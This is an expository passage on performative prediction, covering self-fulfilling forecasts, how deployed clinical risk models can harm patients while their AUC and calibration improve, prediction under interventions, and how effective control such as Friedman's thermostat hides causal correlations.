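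Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that Grunberg and Modigliani's result requires only that the outcome vary continuously with the forecast. This is often a reasonable assumption for a large public, because people have different thresholds for acting and a slightly higher forecast changes only a few people's decisions. It is less reasonable when everyone follows the same rule.

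If g is continuous, a self-consistent forecast exists, but refitting may not reach it. For example, if g(f) = 1 − f, the fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0 will again publish 1, 0, 1, 0.

### Retraining a model on data it has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this analysis from single forecasts to statistical models. In its example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges high interest to applicants who look risky. The high interest makes them more likely to default. Borrowers may also change their finances to look safer. In either case, the model affects the data the bank will later use to test and retrain it.

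Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and let a case z consist of one person's features and outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts case z. The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution of cases, D(θ), that results from using it. Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average loss of model θ on the cases that result from using model θ′.

A model θ* is performatively stable if

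Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ

so that no other model does better on the data that θ* produces. Retraining would return the same model. A model θ° is performatively optimal if

Risk(θ°, D(θ°)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

which compares each model on the data that it would itself produce.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest average loss can differ even in the simplest cases. In the example with g(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f, the model is the forecast f, and the loss is the squared error used in the Brier score. The stable forecast is 0.4, with an average loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But the average loss of any forecast on the data it produces is 0.2 + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0. A forecaster who always says 0 therefore has a lower average loss, 0.20, even though the event happens a fifth of the time. The low forecast is badly calibrated, but it makes the event rarer,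 and rare events are easier to score well on. Someone rewarded for the score would therefore have a reason to publish a forecast they know to be wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition uses three quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model | 0.5 |
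| β | The most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the model or the data | 2 |
| γ | The least curvature that the loss has as the model changes | 2 |

The shift in the data is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves. Raising the forecast by 0.1 moves 0.05 of the probability from "no event" (0) to "event" (1), so ε is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The slope of the squared error (y − f)² with respect to f is 2(f − y), which gives the other two values.

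Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model. In the example the factor is 0.5, which is why the distance to 0.4 halved each time. With g(f) = 1 − f, the factor is exactly 1 and the forecasts alternate. The researchers also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold.

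Under similar assumptions, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Here L is 1, so the bound is 0.5. The actual distance is 0.4. Because the bound grows with ε, the guarantee is useful mainly when people react weakly to the forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the distribution that results from setting the model to θ, an intervention that can be written do(θ). Retraining uses only data collected under the current model and doesn't require knowing how people would react to a different one. A bank can therefore reach a stable model that predicts defaults accurately without learning that its interest rates cause some of them.

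### What researchers have established since

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed and concludes that optimal models remain much harder to find than stable ones. Checking that a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how each alternative would perform on the data it would itself produce. Methods that improve a model step by step are sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is a convex function of θ, roughly one with a single valley. That is a strong assumption, and the original convergence theorem already required more curvature than the losses of most neural networks have.

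If the people using a model understand the public's reaction to it well enough to simulate that reaction, they can search for a good model without testing each candidate on the public. This is a practical benefit of causal understanding that accuracy at a stable point does not provide.

The basic framework also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. A public that has heard two false alarms may ignore the third. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe newer versions of the theory that allow for the effects of earlier models.

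*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and distinguishes two ways a model can change its data. Borrowers who pay off a credit card to look safer change the distribution of the features. High interest rates that cause defaults change the relationship between the features and the outcome. Outside events such as a recession can also cause either change, and the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after the model has been in use for some time. A lender that sees its model getting worse may therefore have trouble telling whether the model caused the decline.

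Perdomo later removed the need for continuity, which matters because institutions often act on thresholds. A school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, so the response jumps at that level. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can still achieve calibration efficiently, without knowing how people will respond, by choosing at random among several forecasts. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown that suitable forecasts exist, but not how to find them.

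One of Perdomo's examples shows how randomising can make forecasts look calibrated without making any of them correct. Suppose an event's probability is f + 0.01 when the forecast f is at most 0.5, and f − 0.01 when it is higher. Every forecast is then off by one percentage point. But if a forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.5 and 0.501, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50.05%, so anyone who groups nearby forecasts together, as calibration tables usually do, will find no error.

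These forecasts are nearly useless. The forecaster always says about 50%, explains none of the variation in the outcomes, and gets a Brier score of about 0.25. No constant forecast would score worse. A forecaster who always said 0 would make the event's probability 0.01 and score 0.01, and one who always said 1 would score the same. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and their outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was very good at predicting.

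### Judging a model by its effects

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many models projected exponential growth in infections, but cases often grew only linearly. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, reports that one evaluation attributed much of the difference to people changing their behaviour in response to the published projections. If so, the projections were inaccurate partly because they helped slow the spread. The same explanation could also be used to excuse a bad model, since nobody observed the epidemic that would have happened without the projections.

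In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen argues that some models should be judged by whether they changed their target as intended. The argument starts from J. L. Austin's observation that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. The promise can succeed or fail, which Austin called its felicity, but it cannot be true or false. Economists who design auctions, or systems for matching organ donors with patients, use models in a comparable way. They try to make the market fit the model by choosing rules that should lead people to behave as the model assumes.

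Designers rely on a prediction of what their rules will do, but Van Basshuysen uses the example of a vaccination campaign to argue that judging the prediction is not enough. A modeller predicts that paying people will raise vaccination to a target level, the government pays them, and vaccination reaches the target. But people would have been vaccinated anyway to protect their families, so the policy achieved nothing even though the prediction was true. Even a true explanation of why people got vaccinated would not show that the policy worked, because the payments might have replaced concern for their families as the reason without changing how many got vaccinated.

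This argument is convincing within limits, because measuring a model's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The Black–Scholes model of option prices is a real example. Traders used it to set prices, and the prices came to resemble its predictions. Its accuracy did not show whether the pattern already existed or the model's use had created it. Comparing prices from before and after its publication was more informative, because the gaps between actual and predicted prices were large beforehand and shrank rapidly afterwards. Van Basshuysen also accepts that a model can successfully change its target without identifying the causes, so this kind of success does not prove causal understanding either.

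Critics object to making influence a goal at all. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". In their view, models should help the public and its representatives weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. Scientists who publish an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home make that judgment for them, without asking what they value.

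Van Basshuysen replies that this is an objection to deception. A modeller who exaggerates the danger of a disease to increase vaccination acts wrongly, even if the aim is good. But honestly telling a government what each policy would do does not distort its decision, because the effects come only after the government has chosen.

In an earlier paper, van Basshuysen and three colleagues were more cautious. They thought that people could praise a model's effects afterwards, but that scientists should not build or choose models for the sake of those effects. Ortmann finds this unworkable, because scientists who expect their projections to change people's behaviour cannot reasonably pretend otherwise when deciding what to publish. He agrees that steering people can be wrong, because scientists may hide what they are doing, take over decisions that belong to politicians, misrepresent the system,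 or bring about an outcome that people do not want. But he thinks that some such influence is unavoidable and that scientists must then be able to justify it.

Another proposal is to include people's reactions in the model, which means finding a fixed point. Ortmann doubts that this can avoid the ethical problem, and the two invented responses above suggest that he is right when more than one forecast is accurate. If the response is 0.2 + 0.5f, only one forecast is accurate, and the critics can reasonably ask scientists to publish it and leave the decisions to others. In the bank example, "certain to survive" and "certain to fail" are both accurate, so an economist who has to publish a forecast would need a reason other than accuracy to choose between them, such as the harm that a bank failure would do.

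## Why accuracy after deployment does not show good decisions

When a hospital uses a forecasting model to choose treatments, the model's accuracy partly reflects how the hospital acted on its forecasts. Hospitals are usually advised to keep checking that accuracy, on the reasoning that a model that has stopped working should make worse forecasts. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that using a model can harm patients while its discrimination improves.

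### The radiotherapy example

In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less, so the centre reserves it for the patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a lower probability of survival, and the centre stops treating them.

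Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours. The centre has therefore withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped, while still giving it to patients who get only the side effects.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months, matching the model's forecasts of 60% and 40%. Without treatment, only 20 of the fast group survive that long.

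Under the old policy there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the survivor had the higher forecast. In 60 × 40 + 40 × 60 = 4,800 pairs, both patients had the same forecast, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

Under the new policy there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one death. The survivor has the higher forecast in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs, and the forecasts are tied in 60 × 40 + 20 × 80 = 4,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71.

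| Policy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Treat only fast tumours | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The Brier score also improves, because death has become more predictable in the fast group. The last row shows the policy the centre should have chosen. It spares 100 people the side effects and causes no extra deaths, but it leaves both scores unchanged. A centre that used either score to choose its policy would choose the one under which 20 more patients die.

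### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study the simplest case in which this can happen. Each patient has one feature X with two possible values, such as a slow or a fast tumour, and an outcome Y that either happens or does not. The new policy treats a patient if the forecast f(X) is above a threshold λ. They then define two properties:

- The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one.
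- The model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. If Y = 1 is a good outcome, this means that P(Y = 1 | X = x) has fallen.

This sense of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the one in the previous section. It concerns only discrimination, and a model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling.

The main theorem assumes that the old policy treated either everyone or nobody, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. A model is certain to be self-fulfilling if the treatment does not make Y = 1 less likely in either group and both outcomes remain possible in each. It is harmful if the new policy withdraws a treatment that helped a group or introduces one that harms a group. The radiotherapy model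 meets both conditions.

The proof depends on a result that van Amsterdam and colleagues show: when there are only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of two shares. In the example, these are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast tumours. Withdrawing an effective treatment from the fast group reduces its survivors and adds to its deaths, so the first share rises from 60/100 to 60/80 and the second from 60/100 to 80/120.

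Because only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUC reveals what happened to that group, as long as the observer also knows the old policy and whether the outcome is good or bad:

| Outcome and new policy | Old policy | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Poor-prognosis patients lose it | Harm | Benefit |
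| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat nobody | Good-prognosis patients gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat nobody | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row covers a very common use of medical forecasts, where a successful model looks like a failing one. Suppose that 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients have heart attacks, that the two groups are the same size, and that nobody receives treatment. The model's AUC is 0.62. A hospital then gives the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have a risk of 20%, and the AUC falls to 0.5. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, the high-risk patients' risk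 would return to 40%.

None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy before deployment. A high AUC on past records, even from other hospitals, therefore does not guarantee that a policy based on the model will help patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only in extreme cases. They found such models with moderate treatment effects, and also when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

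### Calibration after deployment

The change in the radiotherapy example does show up in the model's calibration. The model gives patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them now survive. If nothing else has changed, a team that noticed this gap could work out that the new policy has made these patients worse off.

A team that thinks the model is just out of date will refit it to the new data instead. The refitted model forecasts 20% for fast tumours. It is perfectly calibrated, its AUC is still 0.71, and its Brier score improves again, to 0.20. The centre keeps withholding treatment from the same patients, and later accuracy checks will not reveal the mistake. The model is now performatively stable, as described in the previous section.

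Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second theorem is about models that need no refitting. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data and the new policy treats one group but not the other. The model stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment stayed the same or has no effect on the outcome.

The reasoning is short. The two groups have different forecasts, so calibration requires each forecast to equal the outcome rate in its own group. If this holds both before and after deployment, neither group's rate has changed. But the change in a group's rate is

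(change in the share treated) × [P(Y = 1 | x, do(treat)) − P(Y = 1 | x, do(not treat))]

and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. For the fast tumours it is −1 × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2, which is the gap that the calibration check finds.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the reason for changing the policy.

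The theorem also relies on the feature having only two values. With more features, patients of different kinds can receive the same forecast. Suppose two equally large groups both have a forecast of 40% survival, and a new treatment raises survival to 50% in one and lowers it to 30% in the other. Survival across the two groups is still 40%, so the model passes the check although the treatment has harmed half of the patients.

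It is also restrictive to assume that the old policy treated all patients alike, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others. Treatment may then change in both groups at once, and the table above no longer applies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model may have done harm, when a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

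Their results show that accuracy can mislead in this way, but not how often it does, because they used only simulated data. They point to a similar real practice, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said that Britain's National Health Service did not yet widely use AI models of this kind.

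### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can also mislead because of treatment that patients received before anyone used the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

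Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The doctors added that people with asthma may also notice breathing problems sooner and seek help faster.

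The forecasts accurately predicted the risk of death under the care that patients were then receiving. But someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs the risk under do(treat at home), which could be far higher for a patient with asthma. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to know how many patients will die under existing care.

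The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate type of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care explained these ratings too.

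Nobody deployed the neural networks, so the case provides no evidence of actual harm. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) points out that deployment would at least have exposed the error. If hospitals had acted on the forecast of low risk and sent patients with asthma home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and the forecast would have made itself false.

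A forecast of high risk can look accurate because it led officials to withhold help. Zezulka and Genin discuss employment offices that predict which jobseekers will remain out of work. Some officials have proposed saving the best training courses for people at moderate risk. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them. Under the proposal, these jobseekers would continue to miss out and stay unemployed, so the forecasts would continue to look right.

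### Hidden errors in intensive care and policing

Withdrawal of life support is the most extreme case of this kind. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) examines forecasts for patients in a coma. In a summary of the argument, *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens imagines a patient called Chris. Tests of his brain activity predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. His doctors withdraw life support because of this forecast, and he dies. The forecast was correct, but it would have been correct even if Chris could have recovered.

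Suppose that doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients after such a forecast, and all 100 die. The forecasts would look perfect whether 95 of the patients or only 50 would have had a poor outcome even if life support had continued, so the record can't show how good the test was. Checking calibration doesn't help. If the test had correctly put the chance of a poor outcome at 95%, it would even look too optimistic, because every patient died.

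Researchers may then use these deaths to judge new tests. They would count a new test as wrong if it correctly identified Chris as someone who could recover. Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication* warns that this could entrench a bias towards predicting poor outcomes and increase the tendency to withdraw treatment.

As with the pupil who would have done well anyway, researchers cannot tell from the records whether a forecast changed the outcome. To find out which poor prognoses were wrong, they need patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis, but doctors have good reasons not to prolong treatment just for a study.

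A crime forecast can look accurate because it changes how many offences the police record, even if it has no effect on how many occur. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and the police record 20 in a district with ordinary patrols and 40 in one with extra patrols. A model predicts more crime in the first district, so the police send the extra patrols there and record 40 offences, compared with 20 in the second. The forecast looks right, and a model trained on these records will predict more crime in the first district again, so the police will send the patrols back next month.

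The forecast could look right even if the patrols worked. If they prevented a quarter of the offences in the first district, the police would record 40% of the remaining 75, or 30, which is still more than they would record in the second district.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In a real city, the size of the effect would depend on how much recorded crime comes from patrols. Victims' reports would be a better test of the forecasts because they depend less on where officers are. But in the radiotherapy example, the recorded deaths are real, so better records would not reveal the mistake.

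### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

Many of these mistakes come from using a forecast made under one policy to choose another. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows why including the treatment in the model and comparing the forecasts with and without it can fail to prevent them. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it estimates a risk of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

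The medication probably doesn't cause heart disease. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and PREDICT does not include that history. Changing the entry therefore gives the risk for a healthier kind of patient, not for the same woman after she stops taking her pills.

Using data only from patients who had the treatment creates a similar problem, because doctors chose those patients for a reason. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

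Ignoring treatment altogether can also make a forecast misleading. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during those years. A patient's estimated risk may therefore be low because similar people later took statins, and the doctor may then decide not to prescribe them.

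Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", which estimates P(Y = 1 | x, do(treatment)) separately for each treatment option. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of predicting a liver patient's survival with no transplant, an immediate transplant and a delayed one. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would have predicted 60% survival for patients with slow tumours, whether or not they were treated. For patients with fast tumours, it would have predicted 40% survival with treatment and 20% without, so the centre would have known to treat them.

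These forecasts need more data and stronger assumptions than ordinary ones. Researchers must know when patients started and stopped treatment, and measure everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They cannot confirm from the data that they have left nothing out. Randomised trials of the treatment avoid this problem, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

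Correcting a model's treatment effects can also make its predictions less accurate. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take the effect of a treatment from outside evidence, such as trials, instead of choosing the value that best fits the records. For blood pressure drugs, the best-fitting value often has the wrong sign, as it does in PREDICT. Replacing it with the true effect makes the model more useful for choosing treatments but worse at predicting what happens under existing care.

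At repeated visits, a model can also count part of a drug's benefit twice. This happens if a patient's blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after she starts taking a blood pressure drug, and the model both uses the new reading and subtracts the drug's full benefit.

Sperrin and colleagues address this by using an ordinary predictive model for the first visit and a separate causal model for any later changes. They tested the method on the records of 4 million people in Britain. One of their purely causal versions had a calibration error of 0.005, and the combined model reduced this to 0.001, so the loss of accuracy in that study was small and mostly avoidable. But the method depends on a correct causal diagram, and on the assumption that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure prevent the same amount of disease through that effect.

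Checking such forecasts is also harder, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that the control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased test of forecasts made for untreated people. However, this test uses only part of the data. Fybish and Susnjak mention a related method, in which a hospital collects data by withholding the treatment that a model recommends from some patients. If the recommendation was right, those patients miss the better treatment.

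### Randomised trials of deployment

A model can forecast the result of every treatment correctly and still not improve patients' outcomes, for example if doctors ignore it or already make the same decisions without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing the deployment in a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics have access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who has seen the forecasts for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

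Such a trial does not require measuring the model's accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive in clinics without the model and 40% in clinics with it, which would show the harm whatever happened to the AUC. But van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI models after approval focuses on predictive performance.

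The main drawback of a randomised trial is the number of patients it needs, whereas an accuracy check needs only the records that the hospital already has. By the standard formula, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%. A trial that randomised clinics would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes and so each one adds less information. If each clinic had 50 patients and the correlation between their outcomes was 0.02, each arm would need about 760 patients, or 16 clinics. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

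The result also applies only to the model, threshold and treatments in the trial, and an average can conceal harm to a small group. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper than a trial, and hospitals can do it separately for different groups of patients. But outcomes may have improved because other policies changed at the same time, or they may have been improving anyway.

Models that keep updating themselves are especially hard to test, because the version in use may have changed by the time a trial ends. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes a regression-discontinuity design for them and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular model. The design compares patients just above the treatment threshold with patients just below it, who should be similar in everything except their treatment. This avoids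 randomising anyone, but it measures the effect of treatment only for patients near the threshold. The radiotherapy example would have no such patients, because its only forecasts are 60% and 40%.

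## How effective control removes correlations

The drug in the heart attack example offset whatever had put some patients at high risk, so the model could no longer distinguish them from the others. A thermostat continuously offsets the weather in the same way. The better an agent holds a variable constant, the less that variable correlates with its causes, including the agent's own actions.

### A simulated controller

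Kennaway wrote the smoother thermostat policy and the simple model of the house from the first section as two equations, and simulated them:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

| Symbol | Role | In the heated house |
|---|---|---|
| P | Controlled variable | Indoor temperature |
| R | Target | Thermostat setting |
| O | Action | Warming from the boiler |
| D | Disturbance | Temperature the house would have without heating |

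Under the first equation, the current level of the action reflects all the past errors added together. Kennaway set the target to 0 and the gain k to 100, which let the controller correct a sudden change in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance drifted at random over periods of about a second. In a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, and the correlations were as follows:

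| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length. The correlations are therefore near zero exactly where one variable directly affects another, and almost perfect where the effect is indirect.

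All three correlations follow from the equations. Since the target is 0, the first equation gives P = −(1/k) dO/dt. Over a run of length T, the average of O × P is then −[O(T)² − O(0)²]/(2kT). If the action stays bounded, this average and the average of P both shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, so the action and the controlled variable are uncorrelated. Because D = P − O, the covariance of P and D is then the variance of P, and their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same reasoning gives a correlation of −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999, between the action and the disturbance.

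The action can follow the disturbance closely even though P, the only link between them, correlates with neither. This is possible because the small errors in P depend on how fast the disturbance is changing, not on its level. A heated house is very slightly too cool while the night is getting colder, and very slightly too warm while the morning is warming up. The controller adds up these errors, and their total follows the outside temperature.

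If someone instead intervened to fix the boiler's output, P would equal that output plus D. Each extra degree of heating would then make the house one degree warmer, and the indoor temperature would rise and fall exactly with the weather.

Kennaway also let the target vary at random. The controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the target. The action's correlations with the target, the disturbance and the controlled variable were all about 0.7 in magnitude, but its correlation with the error R − P, the only thing that directly affects the action, was −0.002.

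Which variables are uncorrelated depends on the controller. If the action is proportional to the current error and the target is constant, the action and the controlled variable have a correlation of −1. This is no more helpful to an observer than a correlation of zero, because it makes heating appear to cool the house.

### Why control violates faithfulness

Many methods for inferring a causal graph from observations assume faithfulness. A probability distribution is faithful to a graph if two variables are uncorrelated, either overall or with other variables held fixed, only when the graph's structure forces them to be. In the barometer graph, the reading and the storm must be uncorrelated among days with the same pressure, because nothing else connects them. But a zero correlation between pressure and storms would violate faithfulness, because an arrow joins them.

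The assumption usually seems safe because only a coincidence would violate it. For example, a drug might directly lower blood pressure by 5 points but also cause weight gain that raises it by 5. The drug would then have no correlation with blood pressure, but changing either effect to 5.1 points would create one. If the effects could have any strength within a range, the probability that they cancel exactly would be zero.

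Cold weather affects the indoor temperature directly, through the walls, and indirectly, by making the thermostat turn up the boiler. The second effect depends on the first, because the thermostat keeps adjusting the boiler until the two cancel, so the balance is not a coincidence. If the owner insulates the house or moves it to a colder climate, the thermostat will find the new balance. Kennaway accordingly found that the near-zero correlations persisted when the system's parameters changed and when the runs were longer. Engineers and evolution produce control systems because these systems cancel disturbances, whereas the argument from coincidence treats the strengths of the effects as random.

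Kennaway points out that the observations from each of his examples are faithful to some causal graph, but not to the true one. A researcher who didn't know about the controller could therefore draw a wrong graph that passes the usual checks.

Poor control doesn't necessarily bring the correlations back. In another simulation, Kennaway made the disturbance change about ten times faster than the controller could respond. The action then had no correlation with any other variable, although it still affected the controlled variable directly.

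### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know the heated-house version of this problem as Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good one. He was praising the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and did not discuss correlations. The economist Nick Rowe drew the statistical lesson in a series of blog posts.

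In Rowe's story, a house has an oil furnace and a good thermostat. The furnace burns more oil when the weather is colder, and the indoor temperature stays the same. An econometrician who studies the records concludes that burning oil doesn't warm the house and only cools the air outside. A second econometrician correctly concludes that the weather affects how much oil the furnace burns, but agrees that neither the weather nor the oil affects the indoor temperature, so they turn off the furnace to save money.

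Friedman's article gives a real example using the equation MV = Py, in which the amount of money times the speed at which people spend it equals the price level times output. For a given growth in output, a central bank can keep inflation steady only by slowing money growth when people spend money faster and raising it when they spend more slowly. Between 1988 and 1997 the speed of spending rose, and the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. When the speed then fell, money growth rose to 7.5%. Inflation remained low and fairly stable throughout. Friedman thought this record showed how well the Federal Reserve was using money's effect on prices, though someone who compared only money growth and inflation could conclude that there was no such effect.

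McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, trace the idea back at least to 1963, when John Kareken and Robert Solow used it to criticise Friedman's evidence about money and income. They argued that if a central bank stabilised income perfectly, the data would show no relation between income and money, however strongly money affected income.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in the Washington Monthly, applied Rowe's argument to election campaigns. Campaign staff respond when conditions turn against their candidate, so much of what they do only cancels a disadvantage and appears to make no difference. If conditions are bad enough, a sensible tactic will even be associated with losing, because staff use it when their candidate is in trouble.

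### When a regression can recover the effects

Rowe doubted that statistical methods could solve the problem. He gave the example of a driver who keeps a car at a constant speed on a hilly road. A regression of speed on both the accelerator and the slope cannot separate their effects, because a skilled driver always adjusts the accelerator to match the slope. Rowe argued that data from an unskilled driver would not separate them either, because the changes in speed would then reflect only the driver's mistakes.

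The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) shows that some mistakes do help. A householder measures the outdoor temperature X every morning and sets the heating H to keep the indoor temperature Y at y₀. Shalizi's equations use cooling, but in terms of heating they are:

H = y₀ − X + e₁

Y = X + H + e₂

Here e₁ is the householder's error in reading the thermometer and setting the heating, and e₂ covers all other influences on the indoor temperature. Both average zero and are independent of each other and of X. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = y₀ + e₁ + e₂. The outdoor temperature cancels out, so it has no correlation with the indoor temperature.

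A regression of Y on both X and H estimates the effect of each with the other held fixed. Among days with the same outdoor temperature, the heating varies only because of e₁. The estimated effect of the heating is therefore Cov(Y, e₁)/Var(e₁) = Var(e₁)/Var(e₁) = 1, the true value. Subtracting H from Y leaves X + e₂, so the regression also gives the correct effect of 1 for the outdoor temperature.

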